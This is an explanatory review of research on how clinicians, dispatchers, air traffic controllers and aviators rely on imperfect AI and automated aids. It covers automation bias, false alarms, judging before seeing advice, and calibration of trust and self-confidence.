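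When the AI suggested the correct category for a mammogram, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3%, and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%, respectively. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group had only five readers, so its apparent advantage is uncertain.

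These figures compare mammograms that had right suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, and the second group may have been harder to read anyway. They therefore don't measure how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also far above that of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez points out. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of clinical experiments in which incorrect decision support had a much smaller effect, raising the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%.

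In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain-scan cases with and without AI annotations. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans unaided. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 of 30 readings with the AI and 18 without it, and very experienced readers in 19 either way. The unaided readings make this much better evidence than studies without them that experience can protect against wrong suggestions, though each group had only a few readers.

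### Judging under time pressure

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 limited how long participants could look at still images. The situation did not change while participants decided, but these experiments are closer to real-time work than the mammography experiment.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish physicians and medical students 21 images of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each. Participants first diagnosed every image unaided, then saw the images again in a new order with probabilities attributed to a fictitious AI. Accuracy rose from 64% to 75% overall, but fell from 41% to 25% on the three images where the AI was wrong.

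Without the AI, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower on those three images than on the other 18. With the AI's probabilities displayed, it was 58 points lower. If the researchers had skipped the unaided round, as the mammography experiment did, they might have attributed the whole 58-point difference to the AI.

Participants in Hedman's data changed their minds about as readily for bad advice as for good. When they had first been right and the AI was wrong, they ended up with a wrong diagnosis 54% of the time (174 of 322). When they had first been wrong and the AI was right, they ended up with the right diagnosis 51% of the time (784 of 1,530). Some of these changes were ordinary inconsistency, because even when participant and AI had both been right, the participant gave a wrong answer the second time in 9% of cases.

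Passport checks are closer to real-time work, since a border officer has a queue to process. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 members of the public judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

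The system's verdicts raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with the largest improvement when they had only two seconds to look. Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials with two seconds and 14.8% with ten. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level after two seconds' viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. These falls did not differ significantly, and the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so it remains unclear whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong verdicts. An earlier version of the experiment with different faces showed the same overall pattern, but the result was not statistically significant.

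Rosbach's team asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated again with an AI's figure on screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. Without AI, the average error was 13.6 percentage points, rising to 15.3 under the countdown. With AI, it was 11.7, rising to 12.2 under the countdown.

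The researchers measured reliance by dividing the distance a participant moved from their first estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the AI's figure. A value of 0 means no movement, and 1 means complete adoption. Reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The measure somewhat exaggerates the AI's influence, because people rarely give the same estimate again after two weeks and any drift counts as movement. Drift is less likely to explain the increase under time pressure.

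A reliance of about one half would be sensible if the AI's figure were independent of the pathologist's and equally accurate. Here both figures came from the same image, and the AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images. Participants still moved towards poor advice, though less than towards good advice.

Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 38 were from right to wrong and 29 were from wrong to right, so the AI caused slightly more harmful switches than helpful ones, even though it reduced the average error. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it.

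Under time pressure, people depended more on automation in some older experiments and less in others, possibly because consulting an aid also takes time. In all three recent experiments, the advice appeared automatically, so following it was quicker than thinking again.

### Less effort or a different reading of the evidence

People may follow wrong scores because they stop looking once a machine has given an answer, or because they look as carefully as before but interpret what they see in light of that answer. If they stop looking, designers should make checking easier or more worthwhile. That would not fix the interpretation problem, because an operator can check carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

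Several results suggest that people make less effort when an AI assists them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. In an eye-tracking experiment described by Sánchez, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This suggests that the omission errors came from less thorough searching, although the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

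Morey, Rayo and Woods reject this explanation for their nurses. Their follow-up analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong, and they conclude that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients. But participants who had not checked a prediction could not recognise whether it was right either, so the finding fits both explanations. Reading times or eye movements would help distinguish them, but the AI Frontiers article does not report either measure.

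Hua's experiment offers a better test. The photographs disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so failing to look again cannot explain why participants abandoned correct answers. They must have either reinterpreted what they remembered or deferred to a system they knew was right more often than they were. Deferring was often reasonable, since the system's accuracy was 92.3% and theirs was 65.3%.

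The effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. This suggests that people have a general habit of taking advice, rather than simply being lazy in front of a computer.

Both mechanisms probably operate, even in the same person. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why trainee radiologists said they changed a rating after seeing an AI's output. Their reasons were split fairly evenly among having overlooked something the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear causes. People are not always good at explaining their own decisions, but this mixture is plausible.

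### Explanations and warnings

A common proposal is to show operators why the AI reached its conclusion so that they can spot bad reasoning. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested teaching users how the system reasons, displaying the probability of each output, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. The later experiments provide little support for displaying probabilities. The nurses saw a percentage and Hedman's physicians saw a probability for each diagnosis, yet wrong outputs misled both groups.

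People also followed wrong advice in other experiments where the advice came with explanations. The mammography readers could open a heatmap of the areas the suggestion was based on, and the pathologists saw example images and the cells that the AI had detected. Neither experiment compared people with and without the explanations, so the explanations may have helped a little. The nurse experiment did make that comparison, and the explanations had no significant benefit.

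Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations of what the model did, which the software computes after the prediction. They can change when the input changes slightly, and two methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. A convincing explanation may therefore increase trust without helping anyone tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. He is more hopeful about models that people can inspect directly and about explicit displays of uncertainty. But the nurses' percentage was itself a display of uncertainty, so the form of the display must matter a great deal.

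Teaching people about AI errors in advance does not fully protect them from those errors either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course reduced the damage.

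*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* tested a warning on a much easier task, classifying images made up of dark and light cells, where participants could see the right answer for themselves. On the images where the AI's advice was wrong, unassisted participants made errors only 4% of the time. The warning had little effect at first. Participants who had the AI's advice made errors 35% of the time without a warning and 32% with one. In a later phase, the error rate was 15% for the warned group and 24% for the unwarned group.

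### Recording one's own judgement first

If an AI's output changes how people interpret evidence, one remedy is to have them interpret the evidence before they see the output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's output from the start. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's output.

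Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised their diagnoses afterwards. Judging first did not take longer, which surprised the researchers. Seeing the output first had little influence on how radiologists judged life-threatening findings in the animals, perhaps because they took more care over them.

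Judging before seeing the AI's advice therefore reduces reliance on that advice whether it is right or wrong. Whether this improves joint performance depends on how good the AI is. In this experiment the AI outperformed the radiologists, so agreeing with it more should have helped, but the group that saw its advice first improved only slightly because they also adopted its errors. Judging first had another drawback, because radiologists who did so were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

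Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found more direct evidence that judging first helps protect people from wrong AI advice. Members of the public read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong AI assessments reduced their accuracy more when they saw the assessments before giving their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on choosing healthier ingredients, in which people who judged first resisted wrong advice better but were still partly influenced by it.

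In Hua's study, every participant made a judgement before seeing the system's output, yet their accuracy still fell by 31 to 45% of its initial level when the system was wrong. Judging first keeps the AI's output from affecting how operators assess their own evidence, but it does not help them decide how much weight to give that output afterwards. A nurse who has written down 67% can still change it to 9%.

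In real-time work, operators also cannot always make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output. A nurse on a routine round could note her level of concern in a few seconds before opening the risk score. But if she needs the score to decide which of thirty patients to visit first, she may have no earlier judgement to record. For a pilot who gets a warning on final approach, a compulsory pause could be more dangerous than the bias it prevents.

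If there is time to record the operator's judgement separately, the hospital can also use a formula to combine it with the AI's output, rather than leaving the operator to weigh the two by intuition. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining independent human and algorithm decisions gave better results than either alone. In their own experiment, people did the combining themselves, and joint performance stayed more than 13 percentage points below the software's.

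## How operators learn when to trust an aid

On a real ward, nobody tells the nurse the likelihood ratio of a "low risk" tag, so she has to judge how much weight to give it based on what happened to earlier patients with the tag, what her colleagues say about the software, and whatever she knows about how it works.

### Experience, reputation and visible errors

Lee and See divide the information that operators base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is the aid's record of helping operators reach their goals. Process is how the aid works and whether its algorithm suits the situation. Purpose is what the designers built it for. For example, a nurse on a surgical ward might know that a risk score predicted four collapses last month (performance), that it uses the latest vital signs but ignores their trend over several hours (process), and that its developers intended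 it for intensive care (purpose).

Trust that rests on only one of these can change quickly. If the nurse knows only how accurate the score has been, she may stop using it after one night of errors. If she also knows that the software ignores trends, she can discount the score for patients who are slowly getting worse and keep using it for the rest.

Operators have some trust in an aid before they first use it. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because they trust the education and regulation behind the profession. Reputation and gossip also spread trust through an organisation. How useful this second-hand experience is depends on whether operators can relate it to the situations they face. For example, a nurse on a surgical ward learns little from hearing that the aid works well in intensive care.

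An operator who knows an aid's average accuracy can still trust it too much in some situations. Suppose a score is right 98% of the time about sudden changes in a patient's condition and 60% of the time about slow ones. Because most changes are sudden, it is right 90% of the time overall. A nurse who trusts it at 90% for every patient is well calibrated on average, but she trusts it far too much for patients with slow changes. Lee and See use the term specificity for trust that differs between an aid's functions and adjusts as circumstances change.

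People who are generally inclined to trust automation can be better at noticing when it fails. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, participants who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but Lee and See say that this needs further research.

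Operators can learn only from the errors they notice. A nurse who responds to a false alarm finds out within a minute or two that the patient is fine. If the aid misses a problem, she may not find out until hours later, or ever, if someone else spots the problem first. Operators therefore tend to know much more about an aid's false alarms than about its misses.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

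Operators have reason to respond less readily to alerts after many false alarms, and to check the data even without an alert after many misses. Researchers call responding to alerts "compliance" and trusting the absence of an alert "reliance", a narrower meaning of reliance than Lee and See's. An early theory implied that the two were independent, so that false alarms would affect only compliance and misses would affect only reliance.

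Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 undergraduates, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range, which it did in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and a second had an aid that was always right. The third group's aid gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and the fourth group's aid missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. The researchers told students with an imperfect aid which kind of error to expect.

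| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| The same, on trials with a correct alert | no alerts | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

When an alert came, the fourth group reacted as fast as the students with the perfect aid, even though its aid missed some failures. The group also caught about 95% of those missed failures, but to do so the students had to keep looking at the gauge, and their joystick tracking suffered.

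The false alarms slowed students' responses even to correct alerts, but students still accepted about a third of the false ones. As the researchers had predicted, this group also tracked poorly before any alert sounded, even though their aid never missed a failure and they had no need to watch the gauge until then. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the aid as generally unreliable and stop distinguishing between false alarms and misses.

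A simpler explanation is that the students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alert, since this group got one in 72 of its 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues doubted this because looking early should have made the students faster, and they were slower. The experiment cannot settle the question. Other experiments have found that misses also weaken people's response to alerts somewhat, so the two effects may overlap in both directions.

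Both imperfect aids were much worse than anything a hospital or airline would knowingly buy. One gave a false alarm in 80% of the trials without a failure, and the other missed 80% of the failures. Students did better with no aid than with either. The results are still relevant to designers, who can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing an aid's alert threshold. They often accept more false alarms to avoid misses, because a miss seems more dangerous. In this experiment, though, false alarms harmed performance on the task the aid was meant to support more than the same number of misses did.

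### The alarm arithmetic

The number of false alarms an operator experiences depends on how common the danger is as well as on the algorithm. Suppose an aid has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it gives an alert in 95% of dangerous cases, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it also gives an alert in 5% of safe cases. The proportion of alerts that are right is:

proportion right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

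The base rate is the proportion of all cases that are dangerous. If it is 1%, then 10,000 cases include 100 dangerous ones and 9,900 safe ones. The aid gives 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so 16% of its alerts are correct. If the base rate is 20%, the aid gives 1,900 correct alerts and 400 false ones for the same number of cases, so 83% of its alerts are correct.

| Base rate | Correct alerts in 10,000 cases | False alerts | Proportion of alerts that are right | Dangerous cases among those with no alert |
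| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 1 in 1,882 |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% | 1 in 362 |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% | 1 in 77 |

A nurse in intensive care and a nurse on a general ward could therefore use the same algorithm, learn from it correctly and end up trusting it differently. The intensive-care nurse should respond quickly to alerts but remain wary when there are none, while the nurse on the general ward should expect most alerts to be false but can feel fairly safe without one. If either moves to the other's ward, her learned trust will be wrong for her new patients.

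Better sensitivity would hardly help on the general ward. Even if the aid caught every dangerous case, only 17% of its alerts would be correct at a base rate of 1%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alerts to be correct.

An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. At a base rate of 1%, there are about five false alerts for every correct one, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if ignoring a real emergency is more than about five times as harmful as answering a false alarm. Checking on a patient takes a nurse only a minute or two, while ignoring a collapse can be fatal. The danger is that a nurse who has answered five false alerts will delay responding to the next one, which may be real.

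### Cardiac-arrest alerts for emergency dispatchers

Emergency calls in Copenhagen are a real example of this arithmetic. When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says and then explain how to give chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analysed call audio and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen.

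Only 0.7% of the 169,049 calls that the model processed were for cardiac arrests. The model detected 85.0% of the arrests and raised false alarms on 2.6% of the other calls, so 17.8% of its alerts were right. The dispatchers, most of them nurses, recognised fewer of the arrests (77.5%), but they were right about 55.8% of the calls they judged to be arrests.

The researchers randomly showed or hid each alert, then compared outcomes in the 654 calls where the patient did have a cardiac arrest and met the other criteria for the analysis. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert (296 of 318) and 90.5% without it (304 of 336), which was not a statistically significant difference. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, though the model's alert came about 20 seconds earlier. They were also about equally likely to start giving instructions for chest compressions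 with or without the alert.

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. If they had responded to every correct alert they saw, they would have recognised the remaining 22 cardiac arrests in that group and found the others sooner. Dispatchers were free to ignore an alert, but were instructed to send help at once if they heeded it. Because more than four out of five alerts were false, they may have learned to treat an alert only as a reason to keep asking questions. This is a plausible guess, since the trial did not record the reasons for their decisions.

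The trial also left the alerts little room to improve recognition. It included only calls in which the model had detected an arrest, and dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of those, so the 10-percentage-point improvement the researchers had planned for was impossible. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The alerts may therefore have brought a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

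If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across both groups, but they would also have sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more false alarms, about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, which seems a fairly small burden if some of the 54 patients could have survived.

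Dispatchers also had no good reason to feel reassured when they saw no alert. The model was out of service for about a quarter of calls, and the trial hid half of the model's alerts. Dispatchers could not tell whether the model had found nothing, was not running, or had detected an arrest in a call where the trial hid the alert.

### False conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have dealt with false alarms for decades. Their systems give a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that nuisance alerts made up 62% of conflict alerts in US en route control, which handles aircraft between airports, and 44% for controllers handling traffic near airports.

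Such figures raise the concern that controllers will ignore true alerts or respond to them late, known as the "cry wolf" effect. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in radar records of 495 alerts at working en route centres. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded later. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference version of the study covering five facilities, also reports that more false alerts were not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close.

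This result looks very different from that of the students with the gauge, although about 55% of alerts were right in both studies. The most likely explanation is that the controllers were already watching the aircraft. They often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came, so they could quickly tell whether the alert was about a real problem. The students had to work out the gauge reading from scratch while holding a joystick in one hand.

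If that is right, false alarms do less harm when operators have their own up-to-date picture of the situation. One of the 2009 findings supports this. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the alerting system but were less likely to respond to its alerts. The study was also observational and compared only a few facilities, so it could have missed a small cry-wolf effect.

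Some systems have a far worse record. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from West African upper airspace over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. At that rate, a controller could work for months without seeing a correct alert. The paper warns that controllers may start to ignore alerts altogether, particularly if false alerts sound the same as other alarms.

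The concern revived in the United States after an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. A conflict alert went off in the control tower before the collision, but it was one of nearly half a dozen that evening, according to The Washington Times (2026). The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet but did not issue a formal safety alert. In a presentation on its investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) noted that conflict alerts were common at the airport and called desensitisation a concern. The alert also looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was, so the controller could not use it to tell a routine near approach from an imminent collision.

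The accident does not prove that false alarms had dulled the controller's response. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) describes many causes, including where the aviation authority had placed the helicopter route. The NTSB also pointed to the controller's trust in the helicopter crew. Helicopter pilots at the airport often took responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft by sight. Because this had repeatedly worked, the controller expected it to work again, which made it harder to notice that it was failing. Repeated success can make an operator less vigilant, just as repeated false alarms can.

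### Knowing where a tool fails

Controllers in the United Kingdom also use conflict-detection tools that are sometimes wrong. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, watched controllers at work in two operations rooms, observed trainees in simulators, and interviewed 12 controllers. One controller estimated that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed were never conflicts, and said controllers had to become good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another considered a tool right about 90% of the time but had learned to watch it closely in particular situations where it had misled them before.

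Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as a map of "trust contours" showing where controllers trust a tool more and where they trust it less. This corresponds closely to Lee and See's specificity. Procter and Rouncefield argue that a tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as controllers can recognise when it is likely to be wrong and know what to do instead.

Operators learn much of this from colleagues. UK controllers work in "watches", groups that share the same shift pattern, and members tell each other which shortcuts work and which to avoid. Different watches use the same tools somewhat differently. These tips are more useful than a general verdict on a tool because the controllers handle the same airspace and can compare particular situations. A mistaken belief could also spread through a whole watch, though the fieldwork reports no case of this.

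*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how controllers check their tools. They recognise unusual cases from their own or a colleague's experience, use what they know about how a tool works, and compare its output with other tools when in doubt. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone. These checks require an independent view of the traffic. A controller who only supervised an AI would have fewer chances to gain that experience or form that view.

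Trust between controllers works in a similar way. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, controllers leave more unsaid and use shortcuts that get aircraft through a sector faster. With someone new, they are more formal and spell out their intentions, but they rely on the person having passed the required training and tests. Controllers could start with a similar baseline of trust in a new AI aid if they trusted the process that approved it, and then give it more freedom as they got to know it.

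The fieldwork explains how controllers manage imperfect tools, but it does not measure how often they succeed. Interviews are also less likely to reveal weaknesses that controllers have not discovered. UK air traffic control is safe overall, which fits the researchers' account, but staffing, separation rules and backup systems also contribute to that safety.

### What controllers made of transparent AI agents

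One way to help controllers learn where a tool fails is to show them what it is doing. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud as they watched two AI agents manage simulated traffic. The work is part of Project Bluebird, in which the UK air traffic provider NATS is a partner. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides only on the next instruction to an aircraft. The other, Falcon, searches for the most efficient combination of plans for an aircraft and all the others that affect it.

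For any selected aircraft, the display highlighted the others that, by the agent's assessment, could come too close to it. This let controllers find faults in the agent's reasoning. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk. The controllers judged this too cautious because the faster aircraft was gaining by only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that should have gone back to its own navigation.

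Falcon's display also showed a complete plan for each aircraft. Controllers saw the benefit but found it a lot to take in, and Hawk was easier to understand. A more capable agent may also be harder to check, which could be a problem in live traffic, where a controller may have only seconds to decide whether an instruction makes sense.

Seeing the agents' reasoning did not necessarily make controllers trust them more. Procter and colleagues report that controllers often thought the agents fell short of professional standards and became more negative when an agent repeated a mistake. An agent could be safe and easy to understand and still lose their trust by controlling badly. Unnecessary instructions add to the workload of both controllers and pilots, so this criticism was not simply professional pride. The findings are preliminary and do not show whether these displays would help controllers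 accept an agent's good instructions and reject its bad ones.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

Operators' opinions of AI are not a reliable guide to how they use it. In an August 2026 article on allAfrica, Cindy Hendrikse, an aviation-law researcher and former air traffic services officer, describes a survey of air traffic controllers in countries including the US, the UK and South Africa. Participants said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how AI was already being used in their operations. The survey also found signs that controllers relied too much on automated systems. When they said they distrusted AI, they may have been imagining a future system, while depending on the software they already had.

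A US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), measured trust and behaviour separately. Seventeen military aviators completed four simulated trials of about five minutes each, in which they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications all at once. They could turn on automation for any task themselves, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was about 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. At the start, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in another about their trust in this automation.

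Aviators who were generally more trusting also reported more trust after the trials. But neither trust questionnaire predicted how much they used the automation, and they used it about equally at both levels of reliability. Use varied by task. Aviators turned on the automation themselves in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier.

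The aviators scored higher when they used the automation more, but they did not feel less busy. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation.

The questionnaires may have been too general to predict behaviour. They asked about automation as a whole, but an aviator might have trusted it to track a target but not to handle the radio. People steering or balancing by hand can also say they trust an assistant less even though it helps them more. Operators who doubt an aid may still use it if they doubt their own ability more.

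With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use, because a simple correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Five minutes was also a short time to notice the difference between 70% and 90% reliability, especially while doing four tasks. The aviators had about twenty minutes in all, whereas controllers on watch have years to learn the weak points of their tools.

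## How AI changes operators' confidence in their own judgement

An operator who doubts an aid still has to decide whether they would do better by hand. That decision depends partly on self-confidence, their expectation of doing the task well themselves. Self-confidence and trust in the aid can change separately. For example, a pilot who has not flown a manual approach for months may become less sure of her own flying without trusting the autopilot more.

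Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied how the two combine. In four experiments, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three controllers that they could leave on automatic or replace with manual control. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published an account of this work in 1994, in which the difference between trust and self-confidence helped to predict the operators' choice:

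difference = trust in automatic control − confidence in manual control

Operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to work by hand when their self-confidence was higher. Suppose an operator rates her trust at 6 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 4. A fault that lowers her trust to 5 may not make her switch to manual control, because she still expects the machine to do better than she would. But if practice raises her self-confidence to 7, she may switch even though the machine is no worse than before.

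Operators also differed in how readily they used automation. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and these individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the automatic controllers, but this does not show how much the difference between trust and self-confidence explains alone. A fault affected trust over several trials, not just the one in which it occurred. Operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it.

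### Calibration and discrimination

To find out whether confidence is justified, researchers ask people how sure they are of each decision and compare the answers with the results. Calibration is how well the overall level of confidence matches accuracy, so decisions made with 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten. An endoscopist who makes ten diagnoses at 90% confidence and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A well-calibrated endoscopist would get six or fewer right in only about one of every 80 such sets of ten.

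Discrimination is the extent to which operators are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The three hypothetical endoscopists below each get six diagnoses right and four wrong.

| Endoscopist | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30 points | None |
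| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | None |
| C | 100% | 75% | 90% | 30 points | Perfect |

B is perfectly calibrated but does not know which four diagnoses to check. C is as overconfident as A, but if C has time to recheck four diagnoses and chooses the least certain ones, C will recheck all four errors. Discrimination can therefore matter more than calibration in real-time work, where nobody can check everything.

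An AI aid can make an operator more confident without making them more overconfident. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and average confidence from 65% to 80%, the operator is 5 percentage points overconfident both before and after.

### Agreement and disagreement with the AI

Operators have some reason to feel surer of their judgement when they learn that the AI agrees with them, and some reason to doubt it when the AI disagrees. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, examined how often such doubt changes a diagnosis. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to read three X-ray examinations each. These came from a set of 21 examinations of the arm and hand, of which the AI had judged only 12 correctly. Participants first said whether they saw anything abnormal, then viewed a heatmap of the areas the AI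 had used, and finally saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage.

Students said the verdict had changed their minds in 32.7% of answers, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. Students said they had reconsidered their diagnosis but kept it in a further 27.0% of answers, compared with 12.9% for radiographers. The experiment did not ask participants how sure they were, so these answers are the closest it came to measuring self-confidence.

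When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 among radiographers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among radiographers. For the two groups together, only the rise was statistically significant. Participants always saw the AI's verdict last, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the images again.

Trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups, even though the AI improved their accuracy overall. Rainey and colleagues suggest that participants had noticed the AI could be wrong. But nobody told participants the correct diagnoses, so they could judge the AI only by its heatmaps and by whether it agreed with them. An operator who doesn't learn the correct answer may lose trust in an aid because it disagreed with them, even when it was right.

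Participants took the survey in 2021 on their own devices, often mobile phones. The survey was untimed, so it provides no direct evidence about confidence under time pressure.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of 22 endoscopists as they looked for early cancer and precancerous changes in 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes. They assessed the videos with and without AI and rated their confidence from 0 to 9. The videos lasted up to 90 seconds, but participants could rewatch them, which they could not do with a live patient.

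Confidence rose when the AI was added. Endoscopists who first worked without it changed 122 diagnoses in the second round, 91 from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. Their average confidence rose from 3.44 to 4.23 for the corrections and from 2.80 to 3.77 for the new mistakes. The rise for the new mistakes was not statistically significant, with so few cases, but it was at least as large as the rise for the corrections. The endoscopists remained somewhat less sure of the new mistakes than of the corrections.

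Participants who worked with the AI first were less confident when they later worked without it, but no less accurate. They had already seen the same videos with its help, so some may have remembered the answers. Even so, a drop in confidence after an aid is removed does not necessarily mean that the operator has become less able.

AI advice can correct people's mistakes without helping them recognise that their new answers are right. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants first judged a pair of faces themselves and then saw the AI's advice. Those who correctly rejected wrong advice were more confident than those who made errors, but those who correctly gave up a wrong answer were not.

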